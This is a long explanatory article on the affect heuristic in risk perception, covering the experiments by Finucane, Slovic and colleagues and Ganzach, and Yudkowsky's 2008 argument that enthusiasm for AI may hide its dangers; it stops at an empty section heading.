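# The affect heuristic and the prediction that enthusiasm for AI hides its dangers

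## The affect heuristic and why it matters for judging AI

The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut that psychologists proposed in 2000 to explain how people judge hazards. On their account, people judge both how dangerous and how useful a technology is from one general feeling about it. The more they like the technology, the safer and more useful they will tend to think it is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of advanced AI, applied the affect heuristic to AI in a chapter published in 2008. He argued that people who hope for much from AI would see less danger in it. He took his evidence from research on older hazards such as nuclear power, so how well it supports his claim about AI depends a good deal on what that research measured.

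### Affect, heuristics and perceived risk

Affect is the feeling that something is good or bad. In *The affect heuristic*, Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) write that it arises quickly and automatically, and that a person need not be conscious of it. The words "treasure" and "hate" each evoke a little of it. One experiment they describe suggests that affect can persist after the reasons for it are gone. Participants learned English meanings for some Chinese characters, half of them pleasant (beauty) and half unpleasant (disease). When they later chose between pairs of characters, they preferred those with pleasant meanings 70% of the time. The experimenters then told them that the true meanings were neutral words such as desk and linen. Participants learned the new meanings but still preferred the characters they had first learned as pleasant.

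A heuristic is a rule of thumb used in place of a longer calculation. By the 1970s, psychologists had described several, such as judging how common an event is by how easily examples come to mind. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) added another, judging by liking or disliking, in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. They argued that consulting an overall impression takes less effort than weighing pros and cons, especially when the judgment is complex or the person has little attention to spare.

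Perceived risk and perceived benefit are how risky and how beneficial people say something is, usually on a numbered scale. These ratings measure people's opinions, which may be far from the actual risks and benefits. Cars kill and injure many more people each year than nuclear power does (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016, *What makes risk acceptable?*), yet nuclear power often feels less safe.

### The survey of 1978

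Psychologists usually trace the research back to a survey that Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues published in 1978. They gave 76 people, members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands, a list of 30 activities and technologies that included swimming, handguns, vaccinations and nuclear power. One group judged only the benefits to society, counting jobs, money, enjoyment and health. Another group judged only the risk of dying. Each participant put the items in order, gave the lowest a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that a 20 meant twice as risky or twice as beneficial. The instructions asked for gross amounts, so people rating the benefits of swimming were to ignore drownings.

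All the participants also rated the items on nine further scales, including one for whether people have learned to live with a risk calmly or have a gut-level dread of it. Slovic and colleagues say two findings from the survey led them towards the affect heuristic. One was that dread was strongly linked to perceived risk, and the other was that items judged riskier tended to be judged less beneficial. The data do not support the second finding very well.

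A correlation coefficient, written r, measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. For 30 technologies, the calculation multiplies each technology's difference from the average benefit rating by its difference from the average risk rating and adds up the 30 products. It then scales the sum by how widely the ratings spread, which keeps r between −1 and +1. If the technologies with above-average benefit mostly have below-average risk, most of the products are negative and so is r. At −1, the points on a plot of risk against benefit lie exactly on a falling line. Near 0, a straight line through the points is almost no help in guessing one rating from the other. The square of r is the share of the variation in one rating that the best-fitting line accounts for, so when r is −0.5, the line accounts for a quarter of the variation.

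Fischhoff and colleagues found little systematic relationship between risk and benefit across their 30 items. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the survey online in 2013 with 75 Americans and got the same result. They kept the list, the separate groups and the wording as close to the original as they could. Their r² was 0.005 (r of about +0.07), which is too close to zero to indicate a relationship with so few items.

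Even so, Slovic and colleagues write that the 1978 survey found a negative correlation, and Finucane and colleagues cite it for the same point. Most of their examples do look consistent with one. In the 2013 ratings, smoking scored 13 for benefit and 56 for risk, vaccinations 70 and 20, and antibiotics 62 and 20. But nuclear power scored high on both (58 and 64), as did fire fighting (59 and 56), and food colouring scored low on both (17 and 17). Over the whole list, these items cancel out the negative correlation among the others.

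So the survey is weak evidence for an inverse relationship, in which higher perceived benefit goes with lower perceived risk. In a 1984 study, *Characterising the Perceived Risks and Benefits of Some Health Issues*, 159 participants judged 15 health-related items, and the direction of the relationship varied by item.

### Liking and disliking a hazard

The psychologists Alhakami and Slovic (1994) provided better support by studying the relationship for its own sake. In *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, they used two different measures and found a robust tendency for people to judge activities and technologies as low in benefit when they judged them high in risk. The American participants worked quickly through the ratings as part of a longer experiment. Finucane and colleagues later suggested that this haste might help explain why the relationship was stronger there than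 in some of their own data.

Alhakami and Slovic also linked people's judgments of risk and benefit to their overall evaluation of the hazard. People who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, while people who disliked it did the opposite. Alhakami and Slovic concluded that people confound risk and benefit in their minds. If they are right, a questionnaire that asks about both yields less than two independent pieces of information per person.

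Expert knowledge does not seem to remove the link. Slovic and colleagues describe a survey of members of the British Toxicological Society, who showed the same inverse relationship between risk and benefit. In a second task, the toxicologists quickly rated 30 chemical items, including benzene and aspirin, from bad to good. They then judged the risk of exposure to each at less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. Of 97 respondents, 95 gave higher risk ratings to the chemicals they had rated as bad, although one might expect every risk rating to be low at such doses. The median correlation between the two ratings was −0.50. A toxicologist may rate benzene as bad because of what she knows about its effects, so this result alone cannot show that the feeling came before the judgment of risk.

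### Why the pattern is puzzling

Risk and benefit are different things. Finucane and colleagues give the example of roller blades, whose benefit is entertainment and whose risk is a collision with a car. There is no obvious reason why more entertainment should mean fewer collisions.

If anything, they argue, risk and benefit should rise together. Society will tolerate something that brings great benefits whether it is very risky or hardly risky at all. Something that brings few benefits is unlikely to be very risky, because if it were, the law would probably forbid it. This reasoning excludes one of the four combinations of high or low risk and high or low benefit, the one with high risk and low benefit. If activities were spread equally over the other three, the correlation between risk and benefit would be +0.5.

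The argument that risk and benefit are positively correlated in the world rests on plausibility, and Finucane and colleagues label the relationship as hypothesized. Smoking is an exception, since it is legal despite its high risk and low benefit. Slovic and colleagues are more careful, writing that risk and benefit are positively correlated in the world "if at all". Even that weaker claim makes a strong negative correlation in people's ratings look odd.

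The 1978 survey offers some evidence that people accept more danger from more useful things. For each item, participants said whether its risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer or riskier the item could be. Dividing perceived risk by that factor gave an acceptable level of risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber report that this level rose with perceived benefit, with a correlation of 0.42 using the answers of people who had rated risks and 0.31 using those of people who had rated benefits. When they repeated the survey, both correlations were slightly negative and neither differed reliably from zero.

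### Across technologies and across people

"People who see more benefit see less risk" and "technologies that seem more beneficial seem less risky" are separate claims, though they sound alike, and one can be true while the other is false. In the table below, three imaginary people rate three technologies from 1 to 10.

| | Vaccines | AI systems | Cigarettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | benefit 7, risk 1 | benefit 4, risk 4 | benefit 1, risk 7 |
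| Ben | benefit 8, risk 2 | benefit 5, risk 5 | benefit 2, risk 8 |
| Chloe | benefit 9, risk 3 | benefit 6, risk 6 | benefit 3, risk 9 |
| Average | benefit 8, risk 2 | benefit 5, risk 5 | benefit 2, risk 8 |

Across the bottom row, the average benefit falls from 8 to 5 to 2 as the average risk rises from 2 to 5 to 8, a perfect inverse correlation of −1 across items. In the AI column, Chloe expects both more good and more harm than Ben does, and Ben expects more of both than Ana. The correlation across people is +1 for AI, as it is for vaccines and cigarettes.

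Real ratings can diverge in the same way, if less neatly. When 26 Australian students rated 23 hazards at their own pace, Finucane and colleagues found a correlation of −0.75 between the hazards' average risk and benefit ratings. It was still −0.62 without the two most extreme items, cigarettes and solar power. But when they compared students' ratings of a single hazard, the correlations averaged only −0.12, and the one for alcoholic drinks was +0.07. The students agreed fairly well on which hazards were good and which were bad, but whether a student saw more benefit in a hazard than the others did was a poor guide to how much risk that student saw in it.

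The correlation across people is the most relevant to whether those who are more hopeful about AI see less danger in it. If the public rated some uses of AI as helpful and safe and others as useless and dangerous, that would be a correlation across items. It could hold even if the people most enthusiastic about AI were also the most frightened of it. The 1978 study could not have detected a correlation across people, because no participant rated both risk and benefit.

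### One feeling or a net judgment

Finucane and colleagues proposed a simple model to explain the inverse relationship. In it, a person's overall feeling about a hazard influences both its perceived risk and its perceived benefit, but neither judgment directly influences the other. The two move in opposite directions because a warmer feeling raises perceived benefit and lowers perceived risk. The feeling comes first and directs the judgments. Finucane and colleagues trace this idea to the psychologist Robert Zajonc, who argued in 1980 that people often like a thing first and find their reasons afterwards.

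Suppose a talk describes diseases that AI may help cure but doesn't mention accidents or misuse. If the talk makes a listener feel better about AI, the model predicts that she will also think AI is less dangerous, although she has learned nothing about its dangers.

Finucane and colleagues also saw that the 1994 results could be explained without feeling. People may think through both the risks and the benefits, then report a net judgment whether they are asked about risk or benefit. Someone who believes that nuclear power has large benefits and moderate risks might call it "not very risky", meaning that the risks are small after accounting for the benefits. If asked about the benefits, the same person would subtract the risks before answering.

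Even a little of this subtraction can make a survey show a clear inverse relationship between risk and benefit when people's actual beliefs about the two are unrelated. Suppose each person has separate estimates of benefit, B, and risk, R, which are uncorrelated and equally spread out across people. If everyone reports B − kR when asked about benefit and R − kB when asked about risk, the correlation between the reports is −2k/(1 + k²). The correlation is −0.38 when k is 0.2 and −0.8 when k is 0.5.

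Participants in the 1978 survey were told not to subtract risks and benefits from one another, and their ratings showed no inverse relationship between the two. This fits the net-judgment account. But the survey also used separate groups to rate risks and benefits, and it counted only deaths as risk, so the instruction may not explain the result.

The two explanations have different implications for AI. An enthusiast who rates the risk of AI as low may see little danger. Or he may see a great deal of danger but think the benefits are worth it, and rate the risk as low because he has subtracted the benefits. Yudkowsky is worried about the first kind of enthusiast, but even a strong correlation between survey answers about risk and benefit can't distinguish the two. Careful subtraction takes longer than a quick feeling, though, and in 2000 Finucane and colleagues used that difference to test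 their model.

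## 2000: experiments with time pressure and one-sided information

Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether feeling produces the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit. In Study 1 they hurried about half of their participants, reasoning that people short of time have to rely on a quick impression. In Study 2 they told participants about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology, and checked whether their rating of the other changed too. Most of the results matched their predictions. The size of the effects is harder to judge, and in Study 1 it depends almost entirely on which correlation one looks at.

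### Rating hazards against a clock

In Study 1, 54 first-year psychology students at the University of Western Australia took part for course credit. Each student used a computer to rate 23 activities and technologies, including bicycles, food irradiation, pesticides and nuclear power plants, on a seven-point scale. Some rated the whole list for risks to Australian society and then for benefits, while others rated the benefits first. The computer shuffled the list for each student and each round, so a student would usually rate many other items between rating the risks of pesticides and rating their benefits.

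Finucane and colleagues randomly assigned 28 of the students to work under time pressure. For each item, a clock at the bottom of the screen ran down from green to red in 5.2 seconds. If a student had not answered by then, a yellow sign appeared with an instruction to click immediately, and the computer beeped until the student did. The researchers told the other 26 students, who saw no clock, to take as much time as they wanted. They had chosen the limit after a pilot with ten unhurried people, where it was one standard deviation below the average response time.

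Time pressure made the students faster, but not by much. The hurried group took an average of 101 seconds to rate the risks of all 23 items, or about 4.4 seconds per item, and the unhurried group took 127 seconds, or about 5.5 per item. The gap was almost the same for the benefits. The unhurried students averaged only a third of a second more per item than the hurried group's time limit, so few of them can have weighed the pros and cons of an item such as food irradiation at any length.

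Study 1 therefore compared quick judgments with slightly quicker ones made while a clock visibly ran out. A slower and more careful comparison condition might have produced a bigger difference. The clock may also have mattered more because it caused tension than because it reduced thinking time. Finucane and colleagues expected it to work in both ways, arguing from earlier research that time pressure raises arousal, which makes feelings more prominent, and that watching the time uses up attention that could have gone into analysis.

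### Three correlations from the same ratings

Finucane and colleagues compared the two groups in three ways. Each time, the relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit was stronger under time pressure, but the size of the difference varied widely.

| Correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit | No time limit | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Across items, using the group's average ratings | −0.75 | −0.80 |
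| Across items, without cigarettes and solar power | −0.62 | −0.69 |
| Within each person, averaged over students | −0.33 | −0.45 |
| Across people, averaged over items | −0.12 | −0.37 |

The correlation across items barely changed. Finucane and colleagues report no significance test for the difference between −0.75 and −0.80, and with only 23 items, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

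Finucane and colleagues calculated the correlation between perceived risk and benefit separately for each student, leaving out cigarettes and solar power because nearly everyone rated them at the extremes. A negative correlation means that the student tended to rate hazards they considered more useful as safer. The correlation was negative for 27 of the 28 hurried students and for 22 of the 26 others. But it varied widely between students (from −0.95 to +0.28 under time pressure), so the difference between the two groups' averages is uncertain.

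The p-value for that difference was 0.05, meaning that if time pressure had no effect, a difference at least this large in the predicted direction would still turn up about one time in twenty. The test was one-tailed, so it ignored differences in the opposite direction. Counting both directions would roughly double the p-value, to about 0.10. Finucane and colleagues say only that the difference "approached significance".

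The correlation across people, which is calculated separately for each hazard, changed most. Among the unhurried students, only the correlations for cars and mobile phones were reliably negative. Under time pressure, 13 of the 23 correlations were reliably negative, and the average was −0.37. A correlation of −0.12 accounts for about 1% of the variation, and one of −0.37 for about 14%.

The correlation changed sharply for some individual hazards. It went from +0.07 to −0.71 for alcoholic drinks, from −0.10 to −0.62 for chemical plants, and from +0.13 to −0.41 for natural gas. For nuclear power plants, the usual example in this literature, it went from −0.07 to −0.30, but with 28 students, −0.30 is not quite distinguishable from zero. The correlation for mobile phones became slightly weaker.

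### Why the measures disagree

Part of the explanation is that the students largely agreed on which hazards were good and which were bad, whether or not they were hurried. This agreement produces a strong correlation across items at any speed, and averaging over the group removes most individual differences, which leaves little room for time pressure to change the correlation.

The correlation across people reflects only how students disagree about the same hazard. If all the students gave chemical plants the same two ratings, there would be no correlation to calculate. The affect heuristic should show up in these disagreements if people differ in how much they like the hazard.

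This is also the correlation that matters most for AI, and Study 1 offers two different precedents for it. The inverse relationship was moderate among people with a time limit and hardly present among those without one.

The moderate figure needs some caution. Finucane and colleagues tested the difference between the groups on each of the 23 items and found it significant for five: alcoholic drinks, water fluoridation, chemical plants, natural gas and pesticides. Altogether, 19 of the 23 correlations were more negative under time pressure, but they were not independent results, because the same 54 students supplied all of them. If the hurried group included a few more students who were generally enthusiastic or generally suspicious about technology, that would have pushed many of the correlations down together. The students made no ratings before the time pressure began, so there is no way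 to check this.

People's rating habits can also hide an inverse relationship. Some people click near the top of any scale, so they rate both risk and benefit highly, which pushes the correlation across people upwards. The true correlation between the two judgments may therefore have been somewhat more negative than −0.12, even among the unhurried students.

Later researchers have compared their results with the average correlation of −0.12 from Study 1. *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic*, a survey of unlawful file sharing, found correlations between perceived benefit and perceived legal risk of −0.15 for music and −0.20 for e-books. The paper treats this as a fairly strong effect because the correlations are stronger than the Study 1 average. That average is a low standard, since perceived benefit accounted for only 2% of the variation in perceived risk for music and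 4% for e-books.

Well-known summaries of Study 1 leave out the differences between measures. Slovic and colleagues write that the inverse relationship "increased greatly under time pressure", and Yudkowsky (2008) describes the result in nearly the same words. This description is fair for the correlation across people, which tripled, but poor for the correlation across items.

### Haste as a test of the net-judgment account

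Finucane and colleagues put people under time pressure to rule out the net-judgment account. If careful subtraction produced the inverse relationship, time pressure should have interfered with the subtraction and weakened the relationship. Instead, the relationship became stronger, or at least no weaker, on every measure.

This is evidence against slow, deliberate subtraction, but weaker evidence against a fast version. A student with four seconds to rate the risk of pesticides might instead answer an easier question, such as whether pesticides are good overall. She would be giving a net judgment without weighing anything carefully, and she would do this more often when hurried.

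The fast version is hard to tell apart from the affect heuristic. Finucane and colleagues use "affect" both for a person's feeling and for how good or bad a person considers a thing. Under the second meaning, a ready-made opinion that pesticides are bad would count as affect even if the student felt nothing while answering. The experiment can't show whether the students relied on feelings or ready-made opinions, because nobody asked them how they felt about any of the items.

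A reviewer of the paper suggested that the correlations might have changed because hurried students moved the mouse a shorter distance from some starting point. Finucane and colleagues thought this unlikely, since the scale had no starting point and there was no obvious reason why smaller movements should make risk and benefit diverge.

### Reading about one side only

Study 2 tested the affect heuristic more directly. If one overall feeling directs judgments of both risk and benefit, good news about a technology's benefits should make it seem safer, and good news about its safety should make it seem more useful. Bad news of either kind should do the reverse.

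The participants were students at the University of Oregon, with an average age of 21. They first rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives to American society on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated all three again. Each student read only one kind of text, which presented the risks as high, the risks as low, the benefits as high or the benefits as low. The instructions said that the technologies also had another side, which the texts would not cover.

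The nuclear power texts show how selective the information was. Students in the high-risk group read about radioactive waste, the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and plutonium that could end up in weapons. The high-benefit group read that nuclear power does not depend on imported oil and already supplies "a substantial proportion" of American electricity. The low-benefit group saw the same share described as "only a small percentage" and read that wind, sunlight and energy conservation could replace nuclear power.

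Students in the low-risk group read that nuclear power had a good safety record, with an accident rate comparable to that of other ways of producing electricity. They also read that government regulators were present at every plant and that the accident at Three Mile Island had harmed nobody's health. Afterwards, their average rating for risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their average rating for benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not discuss the benefits of nuclear power.

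The text about safety raised perceived benefit by 0.77 points, almost as much as it lowered perceived risk (0.87 points). Both changes were statistically reliable but not enormous. After reading the reassuring text, the students still rated nuclear power's risk higher than its benefit.

Four kinds of text and three technologies make 12 combinations like this one. For each of them, Finucane and colleagues worked out how reliably the average rating had changed for the attribute that the text covered and for the one that it left out. They did this by dividing the average change by its standard error, which is an estimate of how much the average would vary by chance from one sample to another. The two sets of results had a correlation of −0.75. (By coincidence, this is the same number as in Study 1, but there it described ratings of different hazards and here it describes changes after reading.)

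In 10 of the 12 combinations, the average rating for whichever the text left out, risk or benefit, moved in the predicted direction. The exceptions were the low-benefit texts about nuclear power and food preservatives, which did not make these technologies seem more dangerous.

Yudkowsky writes that the texts had an inverse effect "in each case" and gives the low-benefit texts as one of his two examples, but those texts did not have that effect for two of the three technologies. The mistake matters less for his argument about AI than it might seem, because he is concerned that people who expect great benefits will see too little danger. The high-benefit texts did lower the average perceived risk of all three technologies.

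### What individual students did

Averages can hide a lot of variation, so Finucane and colleagues also counted what happened in each trial, meaning one student's reading of one text. Each student read three texts, for a total of 657 trials.

The paper gives the number of students as 213, but the four groups (56, 56, 54 and 53) add up to 219, which also fits the total of 657 trials. The low-risk group has 54 members in the description of the method and 56 in the results. These discrepancies are too small to affect the conclusions, but they make the exact percentages a little doubtful.

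| Rating that the text covered | Trials | Other rating moved as predicted | Other rating moved the opposite way | Other rating did not change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved in the intended direction | 331 | 45% | 23% | 31% |
| Did not change | 218 | 20% | 15% | 64% |
| Moved in the wrong direction | 108 | 26% | 33% | 41% |
| All trials | 657 | 34% | 22% | 44% |

The texts worked as intended in only half of the trials. In a third, the student's rating did not change, and in the remaining sixth it moved in the opposite direction to the one intended. For instance, a student might read that nuclear power is safe and then rate it as more dangerous. Some of these reversals probably reflect distrust of the text. Others may just be random variation in how people answer the same question twice.

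When a text changed the rating it targeted, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time. If feelings about the technology played no part and the other rating changed only at random, it should have moved about equally often in each direction. Instead, the predicted moves outnumbered the opposite ones by about two to one.

These results are decent evidence of a general tendency, but they don't give much basis for predicting how one reader will respond. In roughly 150 of the 657 trials (23%), a text changed the rating it was about and the other rating followed in the predicted direction. A talk on the medical promise of AI might make an audience somewhat less worried on average, even if most people in it leave as worried as before.

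The texts about nuclear power worked least often, possibly because students already had firmer opinions about it. They changed the rating they covered as intended in 45% of trials, compared with 57% for natural gas. Firmer opinions would fit the idea that one-sided information matters most when people know little, but Finucane and colleagues didn't measure how much the students knew.

Counting trials also ignores how far each rating moved, as Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, their replication of the experiment. And it treats three trials from one student as if they came from three different people, which overstates the amount of evidence.

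### What Study 2 leaves open

Study 2 is better evidence about cause than a survey because students were randomly assigned their texts, so those who read about safety did not differ systematically beforehand from those who read about accidents. The study had no group that read nothing, but comparing groups that read opposing texts serves much of the same purpose, since any change caused merely by answering twice should have affected every group alike.

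Finucane and colleagues argued that a student who reads only about risk has no logical basis for changing her rating of the benefits. When students' benefit ratings did change, the researchers took this as a sign that an overall feeling had changed.

The argument depends on each text being relevant only to risk or only to benefit. But someone who learns that nuclear power supplies much of the country's electricity could reasonably infer that it rarely causes disasters, and a reader told that reactors rarely have accidents might expect them to deliver power more dependably. Even these modest inferences would move the ratings in the same direction as a feeling would.

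A larger difficulty is that the net-judgment account makes the same prediction. Suppose that people asked about benefit report B − kR, their estimate of the benefit minus some fraction k of the risk. A text that lowers R will then raise the reported benefit even if B does not change. For the low-risk nuclear text, the reported benefit rose by 0.77 when the reported risk fell by 0.87, which would require a k of about 0.9. That fraction may be implausibly large, but it comes from one group's averages and is imprecise.

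The two experiments support the affect heuristic in different ways. Study 2 shows that information about either risk or benefit can change judgments of the other, but readers who subtract one from the other would show the same pattern. Study 1 provides the evidence against subtraction, though the effect of time pressure ranged from slight to substantial depending on the measure. Finucane and colleagues acknowledge that neither approach rules out cognitive strategies. Efendic and colleagues add that the original study did not show that affect was the mechanism.

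It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond short factual texts. Based on this experiment, Slovic and colleagues suggest that cigarette advertising that makes people feel good about smoking will quite likely lower their sense of its risk. This is plausible, but the Oregon students read paragraphs of claims about regulators and fuel supplies, not advertisements with cowboys and waterfalls. They also gave their new ratings straight after reading, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the change would have lasted until the following week.

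### Familiar and unfamiliar investments

It is hard to know how risk and benefit should be related in technologies, but finance has a clearer standard. Investors generally want extra return for accepting extra risk, so riskier investments should offer higher expected returns. Yudkowsky explains that buyers pay more for a safe stock, which reduces the return they can expect from it.

In *Judging Risk and Return of Financial Assets* (2000), Ganzach compared how people judge familiar and unfamiliar investments. (Slovic and colleagues and Yudkowsky date the paper to 2001.) Ganzach proposed that people judge an unfamiliar asset's risk and return by how much they like the asset overall, which he called a global preference, but tend to judge a familiar asset by its actual risk and expected return in the financial markets.

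These two ways of judging should produce opposite correlations, and Slovic and colleagues report that they did. If an unfamiliar stock seemed good, the participants, described as analysts, judged it to have high returns and low risk, and the reverse if it seemed bad. For familiar stocks, perceived risk and perceived return rose together, as economic theory predicts.

The contrast is useful because the analysts' judgments of unfamiliar stocks went against a relationship well known in their profession, that higher expected returns usually come with higher risk. An inverse relationship between risk and benefit in ratings of vaccines and cigarettes might be accurate, since vaccines are safer and more useful than cigarettes. The view that the stocks with the best expected returns are generally also the safest is much harder to defend.

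Yudkowsky emphasizes the unfamiliarity of the stocks, observing that a lack of information played the same role in this study as time pressure had for the students in Australia. The two conditions are not quite the same, however. A hurried person may know a lot about natural gas and need only a few more minutes to use that knowledge, while someone looking at an unfamiliar stock could think about it all day and still have little more than a general impression to go on.

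Greater familiarity may also not have the same effect outside finance. Analysts learn that higher risk goes with higher return, and they can look up how a well-known stock has behaved. People who read more about a new technology have no comparable rule to apply and often no track record to check. More knowledge might weaken the negative correlation between their judgments of its risks and benefits without making it positive.

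## 2006 to 2008: the finding is applied to AI

Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* applies the affect heuristic to future technologies, including AI, in one seven-sentence paragraph. The rest of the chapter describes about ten common errors of judgment, for people who assess dangers that could kill much or all of humanity. Yudkowsky wrote it while he was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California. It appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković.

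The book also contains his chapter on AI itself. In *Two draft papers*, an email to several mailing lists, Yudkowsky (2006) asked readers to report any gross mistakes in the two drafts and advised them to start with the one on biases. The biases chapter is about how people judge AI and contains almost nothing about how AI might cause harm.

### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky introduces the affect heuristic with an experiment about airport safety. Two groups of people rated their support for buying new equipment on a scale from 0 to 20. Average support was 10.4 in the group told that the equipment would save 150 lives, and 13.6 in the group told that it would save 98% of 150 lives, even though that is three fewer lives. The researchers attributed the difference to the fact that 150 lives sounds good in a vague way, while 98% is clearly close to the best possible result.

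He then summarizes the experiments of Finucane and colleagues and of Ganzach, and goes straight on to future technologies. His argument has four steps:

1. People judge both the risk and the benefit of a thing from one good or bad feeling about it.
2. They do this more when they are short of time or information.
3. People usually have little information about future technologies.
4. So feeling should polarize their attitudes to these technologies, and what they hear about the benefits will seem to soften the risks.

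Yudkowsky words the conclusion cautiously, calling the polarization "not surprising" and saying that poorly informed analysts "may" rate technologies by feeling. He doesn't say how many people will do so, or what they would tell a pollster. He also doesn't make clear whom he means, because the paragraph begins with "people" and ends with "analysts", the word he had just used for the participants in Ganzach's study. He may have meant the general public or people who try to forecast new technologies, as he did himself, though his only example fits the forecasters better.

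When he wrote that information about benefit "seems to mitigate the force of perceived risk", he was probably describing a mistake. Later in the chapter, he says that people may confuse good news about a technology's benefits with information about its risks, presumably taking it as a sign that the risks are small. On its own, the quoted statement could also describe a sensible trade-off, in which someone sees the whole danger and decides that the benefits make up for it.

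There is least evidence about the effect of information. Finucane and colleagues did not vary how much people knew, and Ganzach compared only familiar and unfamiliar financial assets. Yudkowsky gives no source for the claim that people know little about future technologies, but it is hard to dispute, since in 2006 there was no safety record for machines more intelligent than their designers.

Yudkowsky cites no data on what anyone else thought of AI, biotechnology or nanotechnology. The phrase "not surprising" makes it sound as if he is explaining a pattern already observed, but he doesn't cite a survey that found it. Near the end of the chapter, he acknowledges that psychologists had not yet run experiments on how people think about existential risks (risks to the survival or the whole future of humanity), so he drew on general psychology instead.

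He also assures sceptical readers at the start that psychologists have already tried the obvious variations on the experiments he cites and found the results robust. He means research on heuristics and biases as a whole, but the assurance was too strong for the affect heuristic, since Finucane and colleagues had themselves acknowledged that people might be using reasoning strategies instead of feelings.

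### The draft and the printed chapter

Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* already contained the argument in its final form in a draft dated 31 August 2006. The paragraph on future technologies is word for word the same in the draft and the final version, as is the statement that time pressure "greatly increased" the inverse relationship, which is true of only one of the correlations that Finucane and colleagues reported. The comparison of sparse information with time pressure moved from the main text to a footnote, where "cognitive busyness" (having one's mind occupied with something else) became "cognitive business".

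The draft's conclusion has a more personal passage that the printed version lacks. In it, Yudkowsky recalls that when he took up AI, nobody told him he needed to study heuristics and biases. He came across the subject through a casual online description of an experiment on overconfidence, and found the result so hard to believe that he wrote to the author to ask whether it was real. By this account, he was working on AI before he knew the psychology. He credits his change of mind about AI to working through the problems in much greater detail, and does not say in either version that research on affect caused it.

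### His own change of mind

Yudkowsky uses himself as an example. When he first thought about future technologies, he expected smaller benefits from biotechnology than from nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), and he worried more about an artificial supervirus than about the misuse of nanotechnology. He expected the largest benefits from AI, which "gave me not the least anxiety". After closer study, he ranked the benefits much as before, but the order of his worries had reversed.

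| | Expected benefit | Worry at first | Worry later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology | smallest | most | least |
| Nanotechnology | middle | less | more |
| AI | largest | none | most |

Ranking the technologies from 1 to 3 in each column gives a correlation between benefit and worry of −1 at first and +1 later. Three technologies are too few for these numbers to be strong evidence, but they show that he was describing a correlation across items, within one person.

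That makes his example an awkward fit for the experiment with the clock. The correlation that grew sharply in that experiment was across people, and a story about one person can't illustrate that. The example is closer to Ganzach's contrast between unfamiliar and familiar assets.

Yudkowsky says we should expect the later pattern, because more powerful technologies bring larger benefits and more difficult risks. Finucane and colleagues had argued instead from what society tolerates, but that reason is weak for technologies that don't exist yet, since there has been no chance to ban the bad ones. Yudkowsky's reason does cover them, but only as a rough rule, because great benefits need not come with great dangers. A vaccine, for example, can save many lives without being able to do much harm.

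His recollection may be unreliable, because he was describing views he had already given up, and they neatly fit the theory he was using them to support. But the story is unflattering, and elsewhere in the chapter he admits to another early mistake, a forecast that gave a 90% chance of AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, with the peak in 2018. He now calls that forecast "complete gibberish", so he was probably not trying to make his younger self look wise.

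His comment that the reversal is what one would expect "in retrospect" deserves more suspicion because of hindsight bias, which the chapter itself discusses. This is the tendency to think that an outcome was easier to predict than it was. In one experiment that Yudkowsky describes, people judged whether a city had been negligent in not guarding against a flood. Only 24% thought so when they knew just what the city had known beforehand, compared with 57% of those who learned that a flood had followed. A third group learned about the flood and was told to avoid hindsight bias, and 56% of them still found the city negligent. Yudkowsky may also have been affected by the bias, even though he knew about it.

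Even if Yudkowsky remembered his early calm correctly, it need not have come from a feeling. Someone might be relaxed about AI because he believes that a very intelligent machine would also be kind. That belief about how minds work could be mistaken even if the affect heuristic played no part in it. Working through the problems in detail would change that person's mind, just as it would for someone who had relied on a warm impression. Yudkowsky doesn't say in the chapter whether his own calm came from a belief or an impression.

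### Fear of AI, and other reasons for calm

The affect heuristic should produce too much fear as readily as too little. Yudkowsky's phrase "affective polarization" covers both errors, but his example and closing sentence are about enthusiasm.

He discusses unwarranted fear elsewhere in the chapter, without mentioning affect. He complains, without giving a count, that many news stories about AI cite the *Terminator* films, in which machines try to exterminate humanity. Reporters know that the films are fiction, he writes, but they treat the plot as something that happened once and could happen again. He calls this generalization from fictional evidence. He attributes it partly to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to whatever idea one starts from, and partly to how easily a vivid film comes to mind. He also thinks that films can make people complacent, because in films somebody usually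 saves the world.

Feelings might also dull the sense of danger in people who have no enthusiasm for AI. Yudkowsky describes a study that asked how large a tax increase people would accept to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Respondents offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The most widely accepted explanation is that they were responding to the image of one exhausted bird soaked in oil, which is the same however many birds there are. He argues that people react to human deaths similarly, so a danger to 100 million people does not feel ten times as bad as a danger to 10 million. Someone who expects nothing good from AI might therefore feel little at the thought that it could kill everyone, in which case public calm about AI would be poor evidence of public enthusiasm.

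Yudkowsky treats enthusiasm as only one of several possible causes of complacency. He lists ten possible reasons why more people are not doing something about existential risks, and confusing benefits with risks is the seventh. Others are that nobody can remember a past extinction, and that people can buy moral satisfaction more cheaply by giving to other charities. He adds that people may be waiting to see whether anyone else reacts, as bystanders do in an emergency.

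He ends by warning that a person who dislikes an idea can always find some bias to explain why others believe it, so he asks critics to deal with factual errors first. Estimating the chance of an asteroid strike requires studying astronomy, not the motives of people who worry about asteroids. Likewise, even if an enthusiast's good feeling about AI explains why he sees little danger, the danger may still be small. An optimist could just as easily argue that worried people underrate the benefits of AI because they dread it.

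### The posts of 2007

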